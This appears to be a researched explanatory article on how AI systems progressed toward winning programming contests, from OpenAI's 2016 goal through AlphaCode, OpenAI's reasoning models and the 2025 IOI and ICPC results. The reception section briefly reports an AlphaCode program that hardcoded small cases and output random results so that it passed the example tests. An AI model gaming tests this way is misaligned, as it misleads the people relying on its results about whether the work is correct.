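# OpenAI's 2016 goal of an agent that wins programming competitions, and how it resolved

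## What did OpenAI set out to do in 2016, and what would count as success?

On 28 July 2016 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory that had launched publicly about seven months earlier, published a list of four research problems and asked experts to come and work on them. The second was to build a program that could win programming contests. Contestants write programs to solve set problems within a time limit, and the organisers judge each program by running it on hidden tests.

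In the 2016 post *Special projects*, OpenAI's research director Ilya Sutskever, researcher Dario Amodei (who later co-founded Anthropic) and co-chair Sam Altman invited machine-learning experts to apply to start an effort at the laboratory on one of four problems. One was to "Build an agent to win online programming competitions." An agent here is a program that acts by itself towards a goal. The post justified this project in one sentence: "A program that can write other programs would be, for obvious reasons, very powerful." The other three problems were detecting a secret AI breakthrough, defending computers against hackers who use AI, and building a large simulation with many long-lived agents.

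OpenAI presented winning programming competitions as a goal, not a forecast. It gave no date, named no contest, proposed no measure of success and did not say how likely it thought success was. Its stated reason concerned programs that write programs, so contests were presumably more a way to measure that ability than an end in themselves. They are convenient for this because a computer can judge the answers objectively by running the code, as *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) points out. OpenAI also had people who knew competitive programming well. In *Team update*, Brockman introduced among its early hires Marcin Andrychowicz, who had three gold medals from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the yearly contest for school students.

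### The deadline in the 2017 email

Sutskever gave a date a year later, in a private email of 12 July 2017 to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, and Elon Musk, then co-chair and a donor. OpenAI (2024) released the email during its legal fight with Musk. Sutskever wrote that "programming competitions should be won consistently by AIs" within three years, or by July 2020. In the same sentence, he expected that robotics would be "completely solved", that an AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem, and that there would be convincing chatbots, though none that could pass a Turing test.

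He based all this on progress in hardware. He argued that neural networks, among the oldest and simplest ideas in AI, had been right all along and had only lacked fast enough computers. Breakthroughs, he said, had consistently come from models that took between seven and ten days to train. He put this down to human psychology. When a run takes longer, researchers cannot keep the whole experiment in their heads and improve on it, and when it takes less time they just use a bigger model. If that window stays fixed, the amount of computing that fits into it limits what anyone can discover. Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to get ten times faster each year for the next four to five years, because neural networks split naturally into parallel work and manufacturers were building chips to exploit this. At that rate, hardware would be a thousand times faster after three years, and a ten-day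 training run in July 2020 would do what would have taken about 27 years on the machines of 2017.

Sutskever conceded that several key ideas were still missing, such as how a system that has learned to count could build on that to learn multiplication and then word problems. He said researchers would find the right algorithms once they could run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days, just as physicists would quickly figure out the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator.

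The argument depends mostly on this last step, which is also its weakest. Faster chips allow larger experiments, but they don't determine when somebody will have the missing idea. Nothing in the argument is specific to programming, so the three-year date for contests has no separate support. The email was also a pitch for money. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he told Musk that results would grow with funding. Still, the email includes a deadline and the word "consistently", both of which the post lacks.

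### What programs could write in 2016

Four months after the post, *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) described "a first line of attack" on contest-style problems. The system was given five example inputs with their outputs, not a problem statement, and had to find a program that turned each input into its output.

The program had to be in a small language that the researchers designed for the purpose, in which a program is a straight sequence of calls to functions such as SORT, REVERSE, SUM and FILTER, with no loops. In one example, the input is a list of twelve whole numbers and the output is the list −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. The solution takes four calls, which keep the negative numbers, multiply each by 4, sort them and reverse the order. A neural network used the examples to estimate how likely each of the language's 34 building blocks was to appear in the program, and a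 conventional search then tried the likely ones first. For programs of three calls, one search method needed 1.3 milliseconds per task to solve a fifth of the test set, compared with 80 milliseconds without the network's guidance. The longest programs in the tests had five calls, a length at which there were around ten billion candidates.

One contest problem that the language could handle asks for the least money you need to buy each of your friends a painting, when a shop sells more paintings than you have friends. The solution is to sort the prices, take the lowest ones, one for each friend, and add them up. Balog and colleagues acknowledged that such problems are the simplest on contest websites. Most contest problems were harder, and many needed techniques the system couldn't use, such as search or dynamic programming, in which a program solves a large problem by storing the answers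 to smaller versions of it. The researchers also tried having a network write out the entire program piece by piece, which is how language models write code today. This did as well as their other methods only on programs of one or two function calls.

### How contests rank people

Most programming contests are algorithm contests, whose problems have exact answers, so a program either passes a test or fails it. Experienced contestants often write the hidden tests to catch solutions that work on the examples but fail on other inputs, or that are correct but too slow. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that on Codeforces, a website that runs frequent online contests, a solution counts only if it passes every test.

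The IOI is more forgiving. Under the IOI rules for 2026, contestants get three tasks and five hours on each of two days. Each task is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks. A submission's score on a subtask is its score on the worst of that subtask's tests, and contestants keep their best result on each subtask from up to 50 submissions. So if a first attempt earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks, and a second earns 0 and 40, the contestant scores 70. About half of contestants receive a medal. Roughly the top twelfth get gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze, according to Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*.

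At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours, and there is no partial credit. Under the ICPC rules for 2026, the team that solves the most problems wins, and ties go to the team with the lower total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 for each earlier rejected attempt at that problem. Code that fails to compile carries no penalty. A team that solves a problem at minute 90, after two penalized attempts, therefore adds 130 minutes to its total. The top four teams receive gold medals, and the first-place team becomes champion.

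In a heuristic contest, by contrast, the organisers set one optimisation problem for which no program can find the best answer in a practical amount of time, and they rank entries by how good their answers are. One such problem, from the Japanese contest company AtCoder, asked for a program that picks a set number of delivery orders on a grid and finds a short route that makes each pick-up before its drop-off. Imajuku and colleagues, some of whom work at AtCoder, say that around 1,000 people take part in each of its regular heuristic contests. Short contests last about four hours and long ones a week or two, and contestants submit improved versions throughout.

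AtCoder also holds a yearly on-site final, the World Tour Finals. For 2026 it planned to invite 24 people to Tokyo, twelve for algorithms and twelve for heuristics, based on their 2025 results. In the algorithm final, each problem has a fixed value, from 900 to 2,500 points in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*. Ties go to whoever reached the score sooner, with five minutes added for each wrong attempt. In the heuristic final, the ranking shown during the contest is provisional. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the organisers run everyone's last valid submission on new inputs after the contest, so a program tuned too closely to the earlier inputs can drop in the ranking.

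### Ratings

Contest sites also give each participant a rating, a number that estimates strength from past results. The method comes from chess, where the Elo system turns the gap between two players' ratings, R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub>, into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A is rated 2400 and B is rated 2000, the exponent is −400/400, or −1. Ten to the power −1 is 0.1, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.1, or about 91%. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* gives the same result as odds of ten to one for a 400-point lead. The 400 is a convention. American chess officials already grouped players into classes 200 points wide, and Elo chose the scale so that a 200-point lead would mean a roughly 75% chance of winning, according to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024).

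A programming contest has hundreds of players, so Codeforces compares each contestant with every rival. *Open Codeforces Rating System*, by the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov (2015), defines a contestant's expected place as 1 plus the sum, over all rivals, of the probability that the rival finishes ahead. A contestant who finishes better than expected gains rating. Before one round, the top player, "tourist", had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7. Another star, Petr, had a rating of 3029 and an expected place of about 11.

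The same calculation shows how much harder it is to win than to earn a high rating. In a twelve-person final where one contestant is rated 400 points above each of the other eleven, each rival has a 1-in-11 chance of finishing ahead of the favourite. The favourite's expected place is therefore 1 + 11 × 1/11, or second. In the standard extension of Elo to many players, where the chance of first place is proportional to 10<sup>R/400</sup>, the favourite wins 10 finals out of 21, slightly less than half.

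A system can have a rating without having entered a contest. Quan and colleagues ran language models on old Codeforces problems, placed each model's score in the original contest standings, and calculated the rating at which a contestant would be expected to finish in that place. They allowed eight attempts per problem and assumed that a model answers within the first minute, so it lost no points for slowness. Such results are retrospective, whereas a live result comes from a system that works on the problems during the contest, before anyone has published solutions.

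### What could count as a win

Winning a competition ordinarily means coming first. A gold medal is a weaker result, since it can go to a team in fourth place at the ICPC, or to a contestant beaten by nearly a twelfth of the field at the IOI. The distinction matters because later results range from AlphaCode's average placing in 2022, through gold-level scores in 2024 and 2025, to first places after that.

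How often an AI must win depends on whether the standard is the post or Sutskever's email. The post says only "competitions", in the plural, so a couple of first places would literally meet the goal. Sutskever's "consistently" in the email is much stricter. It can hardly mean every time, since a 400-point favourite loses half its finals, but it should at least mean that an AI starts as the favourite against the whole human field in one contest after another.

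The post specifies online contests, which taken literally makes the goal both too easy and too hard. Codeforces runs online rounds for every level, including a fourth division for people rated 1400 or below, where a win would impress nobody. But the sites have since restricted AI use. In September 2024 MikeMirzayanov barred contestants in rated Codeforces rounds, including those taking part out of competition, from using AI to solve the problems. AtCoder has a similar ban for its algorithm contests, and its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) extended the policy to short heuristic contests from 29 August 2026. These rules make an official AI win in an open online round close to impossible, however capable the AI is. On-site finals fit the post's wording less well, but they are better evidence because the fields are far stronger and organisers are in the room. AtCoder let an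 OpenAI agent into its 2026 finals, but as an exhibition match alongside the human contest.

Ficek and colleagues ran their system live during IOI 2026 under the contestants' time and submission limits. But the IOI did not supervise the run or include the score in its rankings.

The word "agent" implies that no human helps. A person who picks the most promising of a model's programs, or tells it where the last attempt went wrong, is doing part of the contestant's job. AtCoder's earlier rules for heuristic contests allowed people to use AI to come up with ideas and write code, but not to have it automatically and repeatedly improve a solution based on its scores. Those rules excluded the kind of agent described in the 2016 post. Neither the post nor the email limits how much computing power the system may use.

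Finally, the post and the email differ on whose system must win. The post called for people to build the agent at OpenAI, so a victory by Google's system would leave that project unfinished. The email refers only to "AIs", so a victory by anyone's system would count.

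## How close did AlphaCode come in 2022?

When Sutskever's deadline passed in July 2020, no AI system could reliably solve even easy contest problems, let alone win a contest. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) provided the nearest measurement ten months later. It tested four language models on 5,000 problems from Codeforces, AtCoder and similar sites, and counted a problem as solved only if the model's program passed every test. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, solved 0.06%, or about three problems. The other models had extra training on similar problems, and the best of them, GPT-Neo, solved 1.12%. No model solved any of the 1,000 problems at the level of the IOI and the ICPC.

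People had been working on the problem for years. The start-up NEAR paid Codeforces users to help prepare training data. In *Are we close to machines solving ICPC problems?*, AlexSkidanov (2018), who worked at NEAR, wrote that it would be "super impressive" for a machine to solve just the two easiest problems in a division 2 round. One obstacle was that a language model writes a program one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and a single wrong token usually ruins the program. In AlexSkidanov's example, a model that gets each token right 99% of the time makes at least one mistake in 87% of 200-token programs.

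A model that usually fails can still succeed if it gets enough attempts. In July 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model trained on public code. Without extra training on contest problems, Codex did about as well as GPT-Neo did with that training, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) report in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that Codex scored 0.02% on the thousand hardest problems with one attempt at each, and 3.23% with a thousand attempts. AlphaCode, which they built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, took the use of repeated attempts much further.

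### How AlphaCode worked

The researchers first trained language models on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The largest model had 41 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They then trained the models further on CodeContests, a collection of 13,328 contest problems with hundreds of human solutions to each. Part of CodeContests came from a dataset that Ethan Caballero, OpenAI and Sutskever had released in August 2016, a month after OpenAI announced its goal, so OpenAI's early work helped train a competitor's system.

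CodeContests included both correct and incorrect solutions, labeled as such. When AlphaCode attempted a new problem, its prompt always included the label for a correct solution. Ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to every solution it sees, but a contestant needs only one that works. During training, the researchers weighted each token by the square root of the probability that the model already gave it, with a minimum weight of 0.05. A token with a probability of 81% got a weight of 0.9, three times as much as a token with a probability of 9%. This let a model concentrate on approaches it was already fairly good at.

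For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. The researchers added random hints to the prompt, such as a difficulty rating or the name of a technique, to make the programs more varied. AlphaCode then ran every program on the example inputs in the problem statement and discarded those that gave wrong outputs. This removed about 99% of the programs, and on roughly a tenth of problems it removed all of them.

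That could still leave thousands of programs, and AlphaCode could submit at most ten. A separate model therefore generated new test inputs, and AlphaCode ran the surviving programs on them and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest this worked because a program can be wrong in many ways, while correct programs tend to behave alike and so form larger groups.

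AlphaCode solved a problem called Backspace, which gives two strings of letters. The program must decide whether you could get the second string by typing the first and pressing Backspace instead of some of its letters. For example, you can get "ba" from "ababa" by pressing Backspace instead of the first and fourth letters. AlphaCode's program compares the strings from the end. If the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. If they don't, it drops the last two letters of the first string, because pressing Backspace instead of the last letter also deletes the one before it. Codeforces rates this problem 1500, or medium difficulty.

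### Why a million programs

If each program has a probability *p* of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that *k* programs include at least one correct one is:

$$P(\text{at least one correct}) = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If one program in 100,000 is correct, a thousand programs will include a correct one only about 1% of the time. A million will include ten correct ones on average, and almost always at least one.

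AlphaCode must still find one of the ten correct programs among the million. Ten random picks would include a correct one about once in 10,000 tries. If the example tests remove 99% of the programs but none of the correct ones, 10,000 remain, and ten random picks succeed about 1% of the time. To improve those odds, AlphaCode groups programs that behave identically and submits one from each of the ten largest groups. If the ten correct programs form one group, AlphaCode submits one of them as long as fewer than ten wrong groups are at least as large.

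In the researchers' own tests, the largest model with grouping solved 21.0% of problems when it wrote 1,000 programs for each, and 34.2% when it wrote a million. Each further gain of roughly the same size took ten times as many programs. The 34.2% figure is somewhat generous. Li and colleagues checked 50 accepted programs from a smaller model by hand and found that 46% were wrong or, more often, too slow.

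### The Codeforces evaluation

The comparison with people was stricter, because Codeforces itself judged the programs. Li and colleagues took all ten Codeforces contests from 1 to 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants, and submitted AlphaCode's chosen programs to the site. On average, 54.3% of participants did better than AlphaCode, ranging from 20.9% in its best contest to 73.9% in its worst. From these results, they estimated a rating of 1238, which put AlphaCode in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months.

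So AlphaCode ranked slightly below the middle of a typical contest but well above the middle of the user list. Li and colleagues think this is because stronger contestants compete more often. Suppose a site has 100 strong users who enter every contest and 100 weak users who each enter one in five. A typical contest then has 100 strong contestants and 20 weak ones. Someone better than all the weak users but worse than all the strong ones beats half of the site's users, but only a sixth of the contestants.

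Both figures come from simulated entries, since the contests were already over. Time affects a contestant's rank, and AlphaCode's speed depends on how many chips it runs on, so the researchers had to estimate when it would have submitted each program. Its average rank would have been in the top 48.4% with no time penalty and in the top 77.2% with the largest possible penalty. AlphaCode also had help that a live contestant couldn't get. Some problems accept several answers, and for these the researchers changed the example outputs to the most standard ones, which they say gave AlphaCode a slight advantage. Davis (2022) checked with two of the researchers and says in *A short comment on AlphaCode* that the filter also used the outputs of successful submissions to such problems.

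The researchers limited AlphaCode to ten submissions per problem, which was stricter than the contest rules. Without that limit, its average rank rose to the top 48.8%, but it needed an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved.

DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) described the system as "far from winning competitions". By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 1238 would finish ahead of one rated 2400 about once in 800 contests. AlphaCode mostly solved the easier problems and had particular trouble with dynamic programming.

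### Did it copy its solutions?

AlphaCode was trained on millions of human solutions, so it might have been repeating them. To guard against this, Li and colleagues used only training material from before mid-July 2021, months before the ten contests. They also tried submitting old solutions, one from each training problem, to newer problems, and none worked. When they split the problems at random instead of by date, this method solved 4.1% of problems.

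The researchers then looked for the longest passage that each of AlphaCode's programs shared with the training data. These passages were about as long as those that human solutions shared with it, and mostly contained routine code for reading the input. AlphaCode's success also depended heavily on the problem statement. In one test, 17.1% of a smaller model's programs were correct, but only 0.1% were when the researchers reworded the problems to ask for the opposite.

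*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) independently compared 44 of AlphaCode's correct programs with 31,736 human ones for the same problems. Four of AlphaCode's programs were identical to a human program, all on problems with a difficulty rating of 800, among the easiest in the study. Short programs for very easy problems will often match, so this is weak evidence of copying. The paper also found that AlphaCode's code was often slow. On the largest inputs the problem statements allowed, 8 of its 22 C++ programs failed to finish within five seconds.

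Together, these checks make it unlikely that AlphaCode was looking up whole answers. It probably did reuse familiar techniques, but so do human contestants.

### Reception

On Codeforces, the user Una_Shem started a thread about the announcement, and one of the most popular replies was "AI is such a noob". Another commenter called the result amazing but seriously doubted that an AI would consistently solve much harder problems within about 20 years. A third looked at AlphaCode's failed attempts at problems rated above 2000. One program had fixed answers for small cases and did something random for the rest, which was enough to pass the example tests. The site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov, told DeepMind that he had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require contestants to invent an algorithm, but that AlphaCode had performed "at the level of a promising new competitor".

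The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought critics were judging AlphaCode by the wrong standard. In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, he granted that the system needed a million tries, solved only about a third of the problems and resembled a mediocre human programmer. But compared with the AI of his student days, 20 to 25 years earlier, he wrote, "a dog is now holding meaningful conversations in English", and people were complaining about its grammar. He had worked through one of the problems, a story about singers that can be reduced to a system of linear equations. The standard method for solving these would be slow, and AlphaCode had found a much faster one.

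Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, also called the result astonishing, but saw "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet" in the method. He objected first that AlphaCode depends on the example tests. He estimated that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 without them, while most human contestants could manage. His second objection was that the number of programs AlphaCode needs to generate probably grows exponentially with their length. If a 20-line program takes a million attempts, a 200-line program might take a million to the tenth power, or 10<sup>60</sup>. Aaronson added a similar point from a colleague to his post.

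Aaronson and Davis were mostly answering different questions. Aaronson was right about how far AI had come, since the best models had scored close to zero on hard contest problems a year earlier. Davis's objections matter more for whether AlphaCode's method could ever win a contest. More attempts alone would not have been enough, because each improvement already took ten times as many attempts as the last, so AlphaCode needed a model that was right more often.

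### AlphaCode 2

That model arrived in December 2023, after DeepMind had merged with another Google laboratory to become Google DeepMind. Its *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system with the same basic design, built on Gemini Pro, one of Google's general-purpose language models. AlphaCode 2 still wrote up to a million programs per problem, filtered them on the example tests, grouped them by behaviour and submitted at most ten. But it wrote only in C++, because the researchers had found its C++ programs were better, and it used several versions of the model for variety. A second Gemini model estimated how likely each remaining program was to be correct, and AlphaCode 2 submitted the highest-scoring program from each of the ten largest groups.

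Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 past Codeforces contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. It solved 43%, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode. The researchers estimated that it did better than 85% of participants on average, and better than 99.5% in its two best contests. The entries were again simulated, and the estimate assumed that AlphaCode 2 took the problems in order of difficulty and finished the last one two hours into the contest.

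The biggest change was in efficiency. AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 programs per problem to match what the original did with a million. This partly answers Davis's objection about length. Suppose that every line of a program has the same chance of being right. That chance must be about 50% for one 20-line program in a million to be correct, and about 79% for one in 100. So a moderate improvement on each line is enough to cut the number of attempts by a factor of 10,000. But at 79% per line, a 200-line program would still take about 10<sup>20</sup> attempts.

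AlphaCode 2 scored above the 90th percentile when a person specified extra properties to filter for, but such an entry would not be the work of an agent alone. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the system needed a lot of trial and error, was too costly to run at scale and could not reliably match the best human programmers.

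## How did reasoning models reach gold level in 2024 and 2025?

AlphaCode 2 had shown that a better model needs far fewer attempts. OpenAI built on this by training reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of them: o1, a general-purpose model; o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for the IOI; and o3, o1's successor.

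### Training on answers that a computer can check

AlphaCode learned mainly by imitating human solutions, while OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Contest problems suit it because running a program on tests shows whether the program works. According to OpenAI's researchers, o1 learned to find and correct its own errors, split hard problems into parts and try another approach when the first one failed. It could also run code, which let it test and fix a program before answering.

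OpenAI gives few details of the training, but Ficek and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA describe a similar process. Their model wrote 16 programs for each problem. A program got a reward of 1 if it earned full credit and 0 otherwise, and the training favoured programs that scored above the group's average. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The most useful problems are therefore those the model solves only some of the time.

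With more of this training, o3 began to check its programs in a way that human contestants also do. When it was hard to tell whether a program was right, o3 often wrote a second, much simpler one that tried every possibility. The researchers had not programmed it to do this. The simpler program was too slow to submit but reliable on small inputs, so o3 ran both and compared their outputs. In one case, it used random strings of one to four letters. Because o3 could make its own tests, this partly addresses Davis's objection that AlphaCode depended on the example tests in the problem statement.

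### The Codeforces ratings

OpenAI's researchers estimated these ratings from simulated contests:

| System | Estimated rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview, an early version of o1 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with its full method for choosing submissions | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

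The researchers used 12 contests for stronger Codeforces users, held between December 2023 and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. A model could submit ten programs per problem, and the problem counted as solved if one of them passed every test. Codeforces also rewards speed, and a model can work on all the problems at once. To reduce that advantage, the researchers gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts. They then worked out where o3 would have finished in each contest and found the rating that best fitted those places.

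In these simulations o3 solved 73 of 102 problems, but only 3 of the 24 with a difficulty rating of 3000 or more. It still relied on repeated attempts, generating 1,162 answers per problem, about a thousandth of AlphaCode's maximum. A learned scoring function chose which to submit. On one problem only 6 of the 1,162 answers were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct answer about 5% of the time, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first.

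A rating of 2724 would have placed o3 among the top 200 active Codeforces users, but o3 would still have been unlikely to win a competition. By the Elo formula, someone rated 3500 would finish ahead of it about 99 times in 100, and the researchers acknowledged that the very best people were still much stronger.

### IOI 2024

OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI while the contest was running, with the organisers' permission. It had the same time limit and the same cap of 50 submissions per problem as the students.

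o1-ioi followed an elaborate procedure that the team had designed. The team split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each one. It also wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs obeyed the problem's rules. Like AlphaCode, the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and the test results, and submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

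o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. That put it in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal. Choosing 50 programs at random would have earned 156 points on average, so the procedure helped, but not enough.

The researchers also calculated that o1-ioi would have scored 362.14 with 10,000 submissions per problem, just above the gold line of about 360. So o1-ioi had generated programs good enough for gold but failed to select them. With 10,000 submissions, the judge's hidden tests would have identified them, which is help that no contestant gets.

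o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with only 50 submissions for each. It needed no subtask splitting or grouping. The researchers took 1,024 answers per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computing power. But this was a retrospective result, from a version of o3 with more recent training data than the one in the Codeforces tests. That data still ended before the contest, and the researchers searched it for the IOI problems without finding them.

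OpenAI therefore had no live gold-level result in 2024, though later accounts sometimes leave this unclear. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* that OpenAI reported a gold medal at IOI 2024 with o1-ioi and o3, without mentioning that o1-ioi needed the extra submissions and that o3 ran after the contest.

### IOI 2025

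A year later, in Bolivia, OpenAI reached gold level during the contest itself. Its system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. About 27 people earn gold in a field of that size, so sixth place was well within the gold range, but the system did not win the contest.

The system was also simpler than o1-ioi. OpenAI combined several general-purpose reasoning models and trained none of them specifically for the IOI. The strongest model had recently earned a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI used another model and a simple rule to choose which programs to submit. The system had the same time and submission limits as the students.

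OpenAI entered the online track, which the IOI (2025) described as verified "only by the honour system". Companies could instead bring their system to the contest hall, where staff checked that it had no internet access. The IOI told online entrants to state publicly that nobody had verified or supervised their runs for human involvement. There is no sign that anyone helped OpenAI's system, but outsiders must rely on the company's account.

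The arrangement also angered some national delegates. The IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) list OpenAI among the new sponsors and record repeated complaints about a lack of transparency. When delegates asked how much the AI companies were paying, officials would not give figures. The IOI's president apologised for not telling delegates about the AI competition earlier. To keep attention on the students, the organisers made companies wait a week after the closing ceremony before publishing results. The IOI's scientific committee recommended accepting only on-site AI results in future. In an informal vote, delegates backed the idea of an AI competition by 32 to 1 and pushed strongly to hold it only on site.

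### Gold level with an open model

Samadi and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not disclose the details of its method or how much computing power it used. Their own work, also at NVIDIA, gives some idea of what gold level required. After the contest, they ran gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on the IOI 2025 problems. With 50 submissions per problem, it scored 446.75, above the gold line of 438.3.

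The GenCluster method starts much as o1-ioi did. The model writes 5,000 programs for each subtask, and GenCluster groups them by behaviour. It then runs a tournament between the groups, each represented by its program with the longest chain of thought. In each match, the model compares two of these programs and picks the better one. Each group plays ten matches against random opponents, and GenCluster submits programs from the groups with the most wins.

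Most of GenCluster's improvement came from the tournament. Random selection scored 300.10, and starting with the largest groups, as AlphaCode did, scored 299.87. Correct programs are presumably less often in the largest groups on problems this hard. Generating more programs also helped, as GenCluster scored 332.27 with only 50 per subtask.

This result was retrospective and still below OpenAI's score, but it showed that gold level did not require a secret model. In 2026 Ficek and colleagues averaged 468 on the same problems with a much smaller model by letting it revise its programs using the scores of earlier submissions.

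### The 2025 ICPC World Finals

The next big contest was the ICPC World Finals in Baku on 4 September 2025, where 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. St. Petersburg State University won by solving 11, with a total time of 1,478 minutes, according to the ICPC's final scoreboard (2025). It solved its 11th problem two minutes before the end. The University of Tokyo came second with 10.

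OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said that its first answer was correct on 11 of them and that the hardest took nine submissions (quoted in Willison, 2025). The eight rejected attempts would add 160 minutes to its total time, but it would have ranked first regardless of time because no team solved all 12.

*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Google's system, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 problems in 677 minutes. Tokyo took 1,116 minutes to solve the same number, so Gemini would have come second among the university teams. That place looks secure even if the 677 minutes left out penalties and Gemini's ten-minute late start. One user in a Codeforces thread started by jonathanirvings counted 17 submissions from Gemini, so at most seven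 were rejected. Adding 140 minutes for those rejections and 100 for starting each of the 10 problems late would bring the total to 917 minutes, still ahead of Tokyo.

Both AI systems solved Problem C, which no team did. The task was to set a network of ducts so that liquid fills a set of reservoirs as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or anything in between, so there are infinitely many possible settings. Gemini assigned each reservoir a priority value. Once those values are fixed, dynamic programming can find the best duct settings. Gemini then used the minimax theorem, a result from game theory, to show that it only had to find the values that restrict the flow most. The flow is a bowl-shaped function of these values, so Gemini could find the lowest point by repeatedly discarding part of the range. Gemini solved the problem within half an hour, but it failed on two problems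 that St. Petersburg solved.

In Google's system, several copies of Gemini proposed solutions, ran tests and used all the attempts to improve their programs. OpenAI used GPT-5, which was already publicly available, and an experimental reasoning model that also chose which solutions to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and the experimental model solved the remaining one. Rohaninejad said that OpenAI had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC. Another OpenAI researcher later confirmed that the models could run code but had no internet access.

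### Was the ICPC comparison fair?

OpenAI said its system competed under the same conditions as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The system received the same PDF of the problems, had the same five hours and submitted to an official ICPC judge.

The ICPC's own announcement was less clear. A user in the Codeforces thread quoted it as saying that OpenAI's team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", and suspected that OpenAI had given itself more resources and fewer restrictions to outshine Google, whose system ran in a remote version of the contest under ICPC rules. The announcement also said that OpenAI's models had worked "under ICPC oversight", and another user wondered what that had involved.

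OpenAI's statement holds for the problems, the time limit and the judging, but not for the equipment. Three students share one computer, while an AI system can work on all 12 problems at once on as many chips as its owner provides. Neither OpenAI nor Google said how many chips it used or what the run cost, so the results are a poor guide to how efficiently AI solves problems.

Another user asked whether a system could make endless submissions and use the judge's replies to work out the hidden tests. Someone else pointed out that the ICPC judge doesn't reveal which test a program failed, and that OpenAI's system had needed only one submission for most problems.

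The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and correct, and its executive director, Bill Poucher, welcomed Gemini's "gold-level results". But Lin and Cheng note that the ICPC did not validate Google's system, its processes or the underlying model. The official scoreboard lists only the university teams, so although OpenAI's system outscored every human team live in a separate AI track, it did not win the championship.

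### Why benchmarks looked so much worse

Only months earlier, tests of public models had suggested that AI was far from this level. A group of olympiad medallists built *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a collection of problems from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI. In 2025 they reported that the best model solved 53% of medium problems with one attempt at each, and none of the hard ones. They went through the models' failed programs line by line and found that the models did well on problems that mainly required a lot of careful coding, but struggled with subtle reasoning and with problems that split into many cases.

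Huawei's *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) gave similar results on 235 past problems from the IOI and the ICPC World Finals. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solved 25% of the ICPC problems and 6% of the IOI ones with one attempt per problem. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted an IOI solution as a failure unless it earned all 100 points.

These findings are compatible with the contest results. The benchmarks mostly measured one answer from a public model, and the LiveCodeBench Pro figures were for models without external tools. The contest systems could run code, generate many answers and choose among them. Multiple attempts helped o3 in OpenAI's tests, where it solved a Codeforces problem with a difficulty rating of 3400 although only 12% of its attempts were correct. On another problem, rated 3100, only 3% were. OpenAI also had an experimental model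 that outsiders couldn't test.

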